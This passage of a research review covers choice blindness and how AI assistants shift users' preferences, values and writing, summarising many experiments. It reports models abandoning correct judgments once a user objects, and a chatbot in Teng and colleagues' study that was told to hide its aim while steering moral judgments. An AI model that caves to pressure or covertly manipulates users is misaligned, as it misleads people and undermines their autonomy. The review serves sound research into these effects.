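The position of the stockings clearly affected the choices of the group, but nobody can also show that a particular shopper's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) note in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that the stockings article was cited constantly but had no experimental programme to continue it. They proposed choice blindness as such a programme.

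The method comes from Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of faces and picked the face they found more attractive. The researchers then showed them the chosen face again and asked why they had picked it. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs, so participants saw the face they had rejected. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. In the rest, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that these reasons did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotion from the reasons people gave for their real choices.

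The effect appears with food as well as with strangers' faces, which are unfamiliar and may be almost equally attractive. In a supermarket experiment described in the doctoral thesis *Choice Blindness* (2006), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and said which they preferred. When the researchers switched the contents of the jars before a second sample, shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches.

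### Swapped choices between AI replies

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to the comparisons that developers use to train assistants. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better reply in each pair. After four of these choices, the next page showed them the reply they had rejected, with the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. People reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

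One participant chose a reply explaining that "morning star" refers to the planet Venus. The next page showed a muddled reply in which Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised this second reply for giving "specific and accurate information".

Such cases were the minority, though. Wu had language models sort the 200 justifications by which reply they seemed to describe, and checked the results by hand:

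| Justification | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the swap | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Describes the reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Describes the swapped reply | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly adopted the false choice. About a third still described the original one, which suggests that these people remembered their real reasons and may barely have looked at the reply. The 91% therefore measures how rarely people objected, and overstates how often they adopted a preference that was not theirs. In either case, an assistant that waits for the user to object would not learn of its mistake.

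Some people also noticed more than they reported at the time. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap later described the trick in a questionnaire. A paid participant who sees the wrong reply may assume that they clicked the wrong button, or that complaining will only slow them down. Wu also cites research on pupil size suggesting that people in other choice blindness experiments detected some swaps without reporting them.

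Wu then gave the same kind of task to fifteen language models. A model chose a reply and explained why, and the next message calmly said it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Their earlier explanation was still in the conversation, which seems to have helped some of them reject the claim. When DeepSeek-R1 had given only its choice, without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Other models rejected the claim just as often without their reasons, presumably because they could reread the replies.

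But when the user disagreed with a choice and asked for a second look, the models gave way far more often. The median rate was 91.4% among the thirteen models where this test ran correctly. An assistant may therefore accurately recall what it concluded about a person and still drop that conclusion as soon as the person objects, whether or not the objection is right.

Mistaken choices are also hard to spot once they enter training data. Wu trained small models to predict human preferences after deliberately reversing some of the recorded choices. Reversing between a sixth and a third of them, depending on the model, halved the margin by which the preferred reply outscored the other, but accuracy on the usual test fell only slightly. Because Wu introduced these errors deliberately, the result doesn't show how many choices are wrong in ordinary rating data. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for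 inconsistency in real data and found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

### Moral and political views

People know their moral and political opinions somewhat better than their taste in unfamiliar text. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each participant's answers on a survey of moral opinions. According to Wu's summary, people detected between a third and a half of the reversals, far more than with faces or AI replies. But 69% missed at least one, and many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

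In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues then tested whether falsifying people's answers could change how they intended to vote. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, they asked people in Malmö and Lund which of two political blocs they supported, and how strongly. Participants then marked how far they agreed with 12 statements on which the blocs disagreed, such as whether to raise the tax on petrol. Meanwhile, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet with answers that favoured the other bloc, and stuck it over the original.

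For the 113 people who received altered answers, the researchers changed about seven answers each on average and asked them to justify about four of these. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, usually saying that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The experimenter then added up the answers with them. For 92% of participants, the total put them in a different camp from the one they started in, and all of these people accepted it as their own score.

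Their voting intentions moved towards the false score by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points among 47 people whose answers had not been altered. The paper's headline figure of 48% willing to consider changing sides includes people who were undecided from the start. About 29% left the side they had supported, with 10% switching to the other side and 19% becoming undecided. The researchers measured these changes within minutes and then explained the trick, so it isn't clear how long the changes would have lasted or whether they would have affected anyone's vote.

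People who called themselves politically engaged or certain were no better than others at noticing the alterations. But about half of those whose voting intention did not change mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before, which gave them something outside the questionnaire to compare the score with.

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes a larger experiment in Argentina that also altered people's answers to political statements but found no such change in voting intentions. People were also less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. They seem to have kept some part of their original view even though they could not identify the mistake.

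*Depolarizing American voters* (2020) found that false feedback could make people see themselves as more open to the opposing candidate, at least briefly. The paper's explanation is close to self-perception theory. The feedback also flattered participants by presenting them as open-minded, and the paper suggests they might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy". An assistant's summary is often flattering too, and people may be less inclined to check a description they like.

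False choices can also affect later preferences outside politics. Wu cites an experiment in which people's false choices between faces influenced their later choices. Kanwal and Tran review research on unmanipulated decisions and conclude that choosing is most likely to change a preference that was already weak or uncertain.

### How much a "yes" is worth

A user's agreement is evidence for an assistant's statement only to the extent that people accept true statements more often than false ones. In the Swedish survey, participants let 78% of the altered answers they discussed stand. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that users accept false statements at the same rate and true ones 95% of the time, and that half of an assistant's statements are true. After a user agrees, the chance that the statement is true is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.78), or about 55%, which is only five percentage points higher than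 before.

An objection is far more informative than approval. On the same assumptions, a summary that a user rejects has a 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.22), or about 19%, chance of being true. By the same reasoning, the changes that participants in Klingefjord and colleagues' study requested to their values cards were probably better evidence than their final approval.

In an ordinary conversation, a user's agreement is probably better evidence of what they want than these figures suggest. The Swedish participants had little reason to doubt that the marks they saw were their own. A user knows that "What you really want is to go" is the assistant's interpretation, and can doubt it without doubting their own memory. The recommender experiment supports this, since predictions influenced people much less when they heard that the system was still in testing.

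The participants in the swap experiments, however, had made a choice they could remember. The person with the job offer has not, so they have no earlier answer to compare with the assistant's. Like the Swedish voters who held on to their party, they would need something from outside the conversation, such as what they told their partner last week or how they felt the last time they moved.

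## Conversations in which the assistant recommends nothing

An assistant that tries to avoid influencing people by never telling them what they want may still influence them, because it has to choose which considerations to raise and how long to spend on each. If a user told it about the job offer, it would set out the considerations, ask a question or two, and leave the decision to the user. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a conversation like this changes people's value priorities. Compared with reading an AI-written text, the conversation changed them by a moderate amount, but the difference had almost gone by the next task, a few minutes later.

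### Schwartz's circle of values

The study uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges nineteen values in a circle. People who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, while values on opposite sides conflict. The nineteen fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to Change | Independence, new experiences | Conservation |
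| Self-Enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-Transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, tradition | Openness to Change |
| Self-Transcendence | Care for friends and family, concern for everyone | Self-Enhancement |

Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement make up personal focus, which concerns a person's own interests. Conservation and Self-Transcendence make up social focus, which concerns relations with others. In the job offer case, the promotion appeals to personal focus, and the commitment to the partner appeals to social focus.

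Schwartz's questionnaire has 57 short portraits of people, and respondents rate each one from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues split it into three sets of 19, so that they could measure people three times without repeating a portrait. They first checked with 100 other people that the three sets gave similar results. Their main score is

personal focus score = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10,

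where the letters stand for a person's average rating of each group and the multipliers for the number of portraits in it. Someone who averages 4.0 on the personal portraits and 4.4 on the social ones scores −0.4. The participants started at about that level, so they leaned slightly towards social focus.

To compare the four groups separately, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating across all 19 portraits from that person's ratings. Without this step, a person who rates everything 5 would seem to value everything more than a person who rates everything 3, even though their priorities are the same.

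### Three dilemmas and one chat

Two hundred American adults each completed three rounds. In each round, they read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in one set of portraits. One request was almost the same as the case of the person with the job offer, involving a better-paid, more senior post in another city and a partner who likes the city they live in now. Another came from an 18-year-old who wants to be a personal trainer, but whose stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who pays half the household's rent and does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease two hours away.

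The first and third rounds involved no AI. In the second, 150 people chatted with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers had instructed all three models to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason, and not to recommend an action, advocate values or settle the dilemma. Every chat opened with the same question about the main things to weigh, because a model may simply agree with someone who starts by revealing which way they lean. After that, people typed what they liked.

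The other 50 people read a fixed text of about 350 words in the same chat window and could not reply. The researchers had compiled it from the three models' restatements of the dilemma, and it added no considerations beyond those in the request.

### What moved, and for how long

After the chat, people's scores had risen towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the scores of those who had read the text. In this table, *d* is that difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores in the first round:

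| Model | Typical length of first reply | Shift compared with the text | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) | 151 words | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 191 words | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini (3 Flash) | 87 words | 0.31 | 0.37 |

A shift of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentiles. The study found no detectable difference between the three models, but it could reliably detect only differences at least about as large as the shift itself. People moved in the same direction, but their value rankings and advice did not become detectably more alike.

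Almost all of the shift came from Self-Enhancement, as people reported caring more about achievement and power. Self-Transcendence fell relative to the other values, but people's ratings of those portraits hardly changed, so they reported caring about others roughly as much as before. This could still change the decision of someone with a job offer and a reluctant partner, because the promotion would count for more even though the partner mattered no less.

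By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes, the chat groups no longer differed clearly from the group that had read the text. The chat groups' scores had dropped by 0.20 to 0.27 points. The reading group's score had risen by 0.11, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing. On Schwartz's circle, the chat groups' average profiles were still about 60% as far from their starting point as right after the chat. Perhaps advising on several such dilemmas nudges everyone towards personal focus, and the chat only moved people sooner and, for a while, further.

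The third round also used a new dilemma, so the shift may have faded as much because the subject changed as because minutes had passed. The person with the job offer would keep thinking about the same dilemma, and the study does not show how fast the shift fades in that case.

A short-lived shift matters if the person decides while it lasts. Someone who takes the job at the end of the chat has still accepted it, even if their priorities return to normal by the evening. Rahman and colleagues also warn that a profile of someone's values drawn up right after a conversation may partly record what the conversation made prominent. An assistant that saved such a profile could keep using it long after the shift had passed.

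### Why liking the model did not matter

After the second round, participants rated the model on seven measures, including the quality of its replies, its intelligence, its likeability and how much they trusted it. All three models scored above the midpoint on every measure. Together, the seven ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in how much people's priorities changed, which could be due to chance.

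One likely reason is that the ratings had little to do with the shift in priorities. A person can find a conversation clever and sincere whether or not it made them think more about ambition, and because the model recommended nothing, people had no attempt at persuasion to mark it down for. People who only read the text rated it almost as highly as the others rated their chats, although the readers' priorities shifted much less.

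The explanation may be partly statistical. The ratings were mostly favourable and closely related, so they did little to distinguish one person from another. Each person's shift is a noisy measure because it is the difference between two short questionnaires with different portraits. With 150 people, the researchers could have missed a modest link between ratings and shifts. Still, a developer who relied on satisfaction scores would probably not have noticed the shifts.

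### What the models chose to mention

A model can present both sides of the job offer and still spend three paragraphs on the career and one on the relationship. Rahman and colleagues did not measure which considerations the models raised or how much space each got, so they cannot say whether this kind of imbalance caused the shift. They suspect that the shift reflects a bias in the models themselves. Earlier audits have found that the values language models express resemble those of Western, educated and rich societies, where people put relatively more weight on autonomy and achievement. A shared bias would explain why models from three companies had similar effects, but nobody has scored these conversations for the values they express.

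Each model also gave different people very similar replies about the same dilemma, much more similar than the messages people typed, so a lean in those replies would have reached nearly everyone. The total number of words a person received did not predict how far they moved. This is evidence against sheer volume as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the way the words were divided between career and relationship mattered.

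An even-handed conversation might also have had this effect. The participants began on the social side, and if they had been thinking mostly about the partner or the family, a list that covered both sides equally would have drawn their attention to the other side.

There is better evidence that deliberately choosing which considerations to raise can change people's judgments. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot tried to lower initial ratings above the midpoint of the nine-point scale and raise those below it. Its instructions were to sound neutral, hide its aim, and use questions and comparisons.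 To make people more lenient, it brought up considerations such as pressure on the wrongdoer and whether the harm could be undone. To make them stricter, it brought up foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role.

Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where the chatbot steered people to be stricter, and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 where it steered them to be more lenient. People found this chatbot no more convincing than one that chatted with them about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. To the user, such a conversation would look much like one with a thinking partner, but the chatbot chose which considerations to raise to push one way.

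Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tried to isolate the effect of framing. Their 336 participants discussed American defence spending with a chatbot that favoured cuts, one that favoured increases, or a neutral one. The researchers say that all three gave the same facts and differed only in the values they appealed to. On an eight-point scale, support for spending fell by 0.44 after the first chatbot and rose by 0.18 after the second. However, the researchers instructed both of these chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user, so the effect can't be attributed to framing alone. Support also fell by 0.25 after the neutral chatbot, a larger change than the chatbot favouring increases produced, though this fall may be due to chance.

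### Words carried into the advice

The models' wording also turned up in what people wrote. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with the messages that person had received and with messages from someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's content words that also appeared in the messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own chat. The longest shared sequence averaged fewer than two content words, so people were not copying. Their advice was also closer in meaning to their own chat than to the other one.

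Participants filled in the questionnaire after writing their advice, so they may have inferred their priorities from it, as self-perception theory predicts. But people whose advice drew more on their chat did not shift more, which counts against this explanation. The researchers did not score which option each person's advice favoured, so the study does not show whether those who had chatted were more likely to tell the stranger to take the job.

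### Thinking alone, and thinking about someone else

People who chatted spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second round, while those who read the text spent about nine. The chatters also had to write at least five messages unless they ran out of time. Some of the shift may therefore come from thinking longer about the dilemma or from writing about it, rather than from anything the model contributed.

No group in the study spent the same amount of time thinking about the dilemma alone, writing notes or talking to a friend. Everyone in the second round saw AI-written text, so the results show that chatting had a different effect from reading, but not what people's priorities would have been without AI. If ten minutes of thinking alone also makes people more aware of their ambitions, the models added little, but if it makes them think more about their families, the models had more influence than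 the figures suggest.

Participants were also advising strangers. According to research cited by Rahman and colleagues, people focus more on what is desirable in principle when they give advice than when they choose for themselves. It is easier to tell a stranger to put their career first if you won't have to live with the partner's disappointment. The researchers gave everyone the same dilemmas so that they could compare participants' responses. They point out that people discussing their own lives might talk longer, disclose more and return for further conversations, which could make the effect larger. The effect could also be smaller, because the person with the job offer knows a great deal about their partner that a list of considerations is unlikely to displace.

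### Self-descriptions that move towards the chatbot's

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when people talked about themselves. Their 92 participants rated how well 20 personality traits described them, chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes, and rated themselves again. Half discussed personal questions, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The rest discussed topics such as why cats are popular on the internet. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the ratings.

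Among people who discussed personal questions, the average gap between their self-rating and GPT-4o's shrank from about 21 to 19 percentage points per trait. In the other group, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance. The traits almost never came up in conversation, so the chatbot was not simply telling people what they were like. Of the 46 people in the personal group, 33 said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

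A shift of two points out of a hundred is small, and GPT-4o's personality may not have caused it. Most of the 20 traits were positive. If GPT-4o rated itself favourably, anyone who felt a little better about themselves after a pleasant chat would have moved towards its ratings. People who moved further did enjoy the conversation more. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to test whether people who talked to a chatbot with a different personality moved towards that chatbot's ratings instead. They also did not follow up with participants later, and they describe the changes as short-term.

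### Effects two weeks later

Teng and colleagues asked participants to rate the same acts again after 14 to 16 days, and 47 did. The ratings had not returned to their original levels. They averaged 4.7 where the chatbot had pushed for strictness and 6.8 where it had pushed for leniency, slightly further from the starting point than right after the chat. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed showed no significant change overall.

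This evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than it looks, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway. The researchers checked for this drift by looking at undiscussed acts that people had first rated above the midpoint. Those ratings were stable over the few minutes of an unrelated chat, so the immediate effect seems real. But over the next two weeks the ratings of undiscussed acts fell while those of discussed acts stayed where they were, which narrowed the gap between them. Some of the apparently lasting change would therefore have happened without the chatbot.

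An experiment that compared two chatbots with opposing moral principles does not have this problem. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a model that argued either from rules that must not be broken or from the best overall outcome. Each group's judgments moved towards its model's principles. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they leaned towards outcomes. Two weeks later, most of both differences remained, at 0.53 and 0.73.

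These effects lasted for weeks, whereas the one Rahman and colleagues found faded within minutes. One difference is that the chatbots in the two longer studies argued for a side, and people may remember an argument after they have forgotten a change of emphasis. Lyu and colleagues' participants also talked through 20 dilemmas rather than one. The studies measured different things, too. In both longer studies, people judged the same cases again and could remember their earlier conclusions. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and new portraits, which could only have revealed a general change in priorities. Their participants might still have judged the job offer differently two weeks later if the researchers had asked them.

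Teng and colleagues found that five-minute chats about an unrelated topic, cats or dogs, did not change people's moral judgments. This does not show whether a neutral conversation about the moral question itself would change them.

Changes in general values can last longer than a few minutes. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, done without AI, that was designed to make people care more about others. Its effects were still detectable four weeks later. Like the persuasive chatbots, that exercise aimed to move people in a particular direction. No study has yet shown an effect lasting weeks after a conversation in which the assistant took no side.

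### Months of repeated use

None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use. Each brief shift might fade completely before the next conversation, so that even a year of them would have no lasting effect. Each might instead leave a small change that is undetectable after one chat but large enough to matter after a hundred. People might also get used to the assistant's emphasis and stop responding to it. Rahman and colleagues list as open questions whether the shifts recur, weaken with familiarity or accumulate, and Li and colleagues say the same of repeated changes in how people see themselves.

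Someone who discusses the job offer with an assistant every evening for a week might come to each conversation with priorities that the last one had shifted. If they described their situation in line with those priorities, the assistant's next reply would build on its own earlier influence. Researchers could use logs of real use to see whether such a person's statements had changed, but the change might have other causes, since people's lives also change over months and people choose when to ask. To find out what the assistant contributed, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use one for their personal decisions or to do without, and measure their values again well after the last conversation.

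## Whether people's preferences and values become more alike

An assistant that shifts one person's priorities may be doing the same to millions of others. The worry about homogenization combines three claims that people often confuse: that models give similar replies, that what people write and buy with a model's help becomes similar, and that people come to hold similar values even when they aren't using an assistant. Models could all give much the same answer to "What do I really want?" without their users coming to want the same thing.

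Each claim needs its own evidence. To test whether models' replies are unusually alike, researchers need many replies to the same request and some idea of how much people's own answers would vary. To test whether assistants make people's writing and choices more alike, they need to have some people work with an assistant and others without one, then compare how much people differ within each group. For values, they need to measure the same people before and after they use an assistant, preferably months apart, and check whether the differences between them have shrunk.

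### Moving closer and moving together

Most studies of influence report averages, and an average doesn't show whether people became more alike. Suppose three people with similar job offers each rate how much their career should matter relative to their relationship, from 0 (only the relationship matters) to 100 (only the career matters). They then talk to the same assistant, whose replies reflect a position of 80.

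| | A | B | C | Average | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way to 80 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 50 | 30 |
| Everyone moves up by 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 40 |

The average can rise by 10 points through a common shift or through convergence. In a common shift, everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, so the differences between people don't change. In convergence, everyone moves part of the way towards one position, so the people furthest from it move most and the differences shrink. If everyone moves a fraction w of the way, the difference between any two people shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size. A predicted rating likewise moves a single viewer's answer part of the way towards the prediction.

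The effect of many conversations depends on whether people have a view of their own to return to. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) derives this result for writing style, and the same mathematics applies to these ratings. If the three people begin each conversation with the rating they held at the end of the last one, the gap shrinks from 40 to under 10 after five conversations and eventually disappears. If they keep drifting back toward their original views, their ratings can settle at 35, 50 and 65.

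Now suppose that developers keep retraining the assistant on what these three people say. Its position drifts from 80 to 40, the average of their own views, and they settle at 25, 40 and 55. Their average returns to 40, but the gap between the highest and lowest is still 30, so a study that compared only averages would find no effect.

### Models that give similar replies

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence about models' replies. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot logs, such as for a motto or a product description, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They used another program to turn each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity of two replies from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

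When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its replies was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Replies to different requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed replies from 43 of the models. Two replies to the same request scored about 0.7 even when their ideas were quite different, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, depending on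 how the researchers sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. The models do resemble each other, but much of the score comes from answering the same request in the same kind of prose.

Counting ideas avoids this problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies included a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have been comparing it to a river since Heraclitus. Nobody knows how often people would make that comparison if asked today. The researchers ran a small pilot study to find out, but did not use the answers because they suspected that their paid participants had taken most of them from language models.

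*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does include a human comparison, which concerns values. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the best of four replies to each. One was a model's default reply. The researchers prepared the other three, two expressing opposing values and one balanced. Most sets of replies contrasted traditional and religious values with secular ones, or economic and physical security with self-expression. For example, a reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" could focus on the comfort of faith or on how healing takes time.

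In every country, people's scores centred on the balanced position, with many people on either side of both scales. The researchers had 21 models answer the same requests in their own words, and another model placed the answers on the same scales. In English, all 21 models' answers were almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the region the models' answers covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards tradition and security.

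Part of this contrast comes from how the study measured the two groups. Each person made at most about 14 relevant choices, split between two scales, while each model's score covered every relevant request, so chance spreads people's scores more than the models' scores. People also picked from prepared replies, whereas the models wrote their own. But neither difference explains why all the models leaned the same way when people did not.

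Training can preserve the lean, because developers adjust assistants to fit people's choices between replies that models have written. If none of the replies mentions faith, a person who would have preferred one that does can't show that preference. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four replies to a request in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply. Standard training methods then failed to learn a preference for such replies.

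### Essays written with the same assistant

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment on people's own writing, with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each spent their whole life in one country. Each participant wrote three short texts in English, about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an English email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly gave some participants autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o and had the rest write without them. They did not tell the model to favour either culture, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

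The researchers compared Indian and American texts on the same topic, using the same kind of similarity score as Jiang and colleagues. The average score rose from 0.48 when people wrote alone to 0.54 when they had suggestions. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less. A program trained to tell the two nationalities apart correctly identified the writer's nationality for 90.6% of the unaided texts and 83.5% of the aided ones. For the emails, where writers didn't need to mention national dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing.

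With the model's suggestions, Indian participants' texts moved closer to those of unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans' texts moved closer to those of unaided Indians by only 0.12. Indian participants also took more of their text from the model (53% against 42%). One Indian participant who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali, while another who had suggestions called the festival a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

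Unlike *Artificial Hivemind*, this experiment includes a group who wrote without suggestions, so it can show that the suggestions made the texts more alike. The result is less certain than it looks, because the calculation treats thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them. About half of each aided text also came from the same model, so those texts were bound to resemble each other somewhat even if the writers had not changed.

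The foods, festivals and people that participants named as their favourites come closer to showing their preferences, but the evidence from them is weak. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose sushi, compared with three of the 36 who had AI suggestions. The share who chose Christmas was nearly the same in both groups (12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them). Indian public figures made up 54% of the choices without suggestions and 44% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

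Other research finds that writing becomes more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, reviews experiments in which argumentative essays varied less between authors who wrote with a model. In another experiment, ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar. The paper also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

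AI editing can shift people's writing in a common direction and also make it more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares students' revisions of their own 86 essays about self-driving cars with revisions by three AI models, all based on the same expert comments. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions. Each model made larger changes, which moved the essays in a common direction and left them less varied.

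How far this applies to ordinary writing depends on how much of the writing people leave to AI. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looks for traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts. These traces have weakened since language models came into use, but they weakened more in an experiment where a single model rewrote every abstract. In practice, authors use different tools, and many use them for only a few sentences or not at all.

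### Agents that buy the same products

If people let an AI agent choose for them, their choices could become more alike than their writing. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had three 2025 models choose among eight products in each of eight categories. They told the models that the shopper had given no particular requirements, and asked them to pick something that would suit "a typical person".

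If an agent had spread its choices evenly, it would have picked each product 12.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands sold nothing. Because the models had different favourites, purchases would concentrate most if everyone used the same model.

Some of the concentration came from where products appeared on the page. A product that Claude picked 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and the products' market shares changed substantially. Shoppers who relied on the model would have started buying different brands even though what they wanted hadn't changed.

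Allouah and colleagues did not compare the agents with human shoppers, who also favour bestsellers and products at the top of the page. The agents also had no information about the person they were buying for. When the instructions named a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models almost always followed them. The study therefore shows how agents' choices can concentrate on a few products when people leave their preferences unstated. Some people who would get the same stapler may not care which one they have.

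Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, argue that demand from AI agents may be more uniform than demand from people, and that profiles of individual users could restore some of the variety. They offer no new data but cite evidence that models follow uncommon preferences less reliably. If so, people with unusual tastes would benefit least from a profile, although they have the most to lose without one.

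### How people might stay different

Personalisation could preserve differences by giving each person a different assistant. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, an assistant that learns mainly from its own user can stay close to that user's style and away from everyone else's. In the example of the three ratings, assistants that learned only from their own users would end up at 20, 40 and 60, and the gap of 40 would return. But the small gains that Chen and colleagues got from individual data suggest that assistants may learn too little about each user for this to work.

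An assistant that follows its user too readily could even push people's views further apart. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, assistants made writers' opinions sound more extreme than they did in the writers' own paragraphs. If people come to believe these stronger versions, someone at 20 might move to 15 and someone at 60 to 65.

Users can also ask for something other than the default. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four replies "that represent diverse values", the share of sets containing a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing one that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%. One model prompted this way produced more useful variety for training than 21 models answering normally.

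Schaeffer and colleagues told models that they were poets known for startling imagery. This lowered the share of classifiable replies that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. People also have to think of giving such an instruction, and someone who wants to know "What do I really want?" is hoping for one answer.

An assistant might also help people express uncommon tastes. Suppose the person with the job offer has never cared about promotion but can't explain why, so they tell everyone the timing is bad. If an assistant helped them put their indifference into words, their stated preference would become less like other people's. None of these experiments measured how often this happens. Agarwal and colleagues did find that suggestions made the vocabulary of Indian participants' texts more varied, but this raised it to the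 level of the Americans' texts, which removed a difference between the two groups.

### From similar words to similar values

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that language models make people's thinking more alike, as well as their wording. Models learn to predict likely text, so they favour common phrasings and views, especially those of better-off people in English-speaking countries, who are overrepresented in the training data. Millions of people then use the same few systems to write and think. Even small, insular groups can develop distinct views based on their own experience, but these differences may not form if a system gives everyone the same starting point. Models also increasingly generate the training data for later models, which could further narrow the range of phrasings and views.

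The evidence is fairly good for the early steps of this argument but weaker for the step from what people write to what they value. For that step, Sourati and colleagues cite Jakesch and colleagues' experiment with biased autocomplete and the essays from India. But the experiment compared average opinions, so it may show only that opinions shifted in the same direction, not that they became more alike. Sourati and colleagues list the long-term effects on people's thinking as an open question because nobody has done long-term studies.

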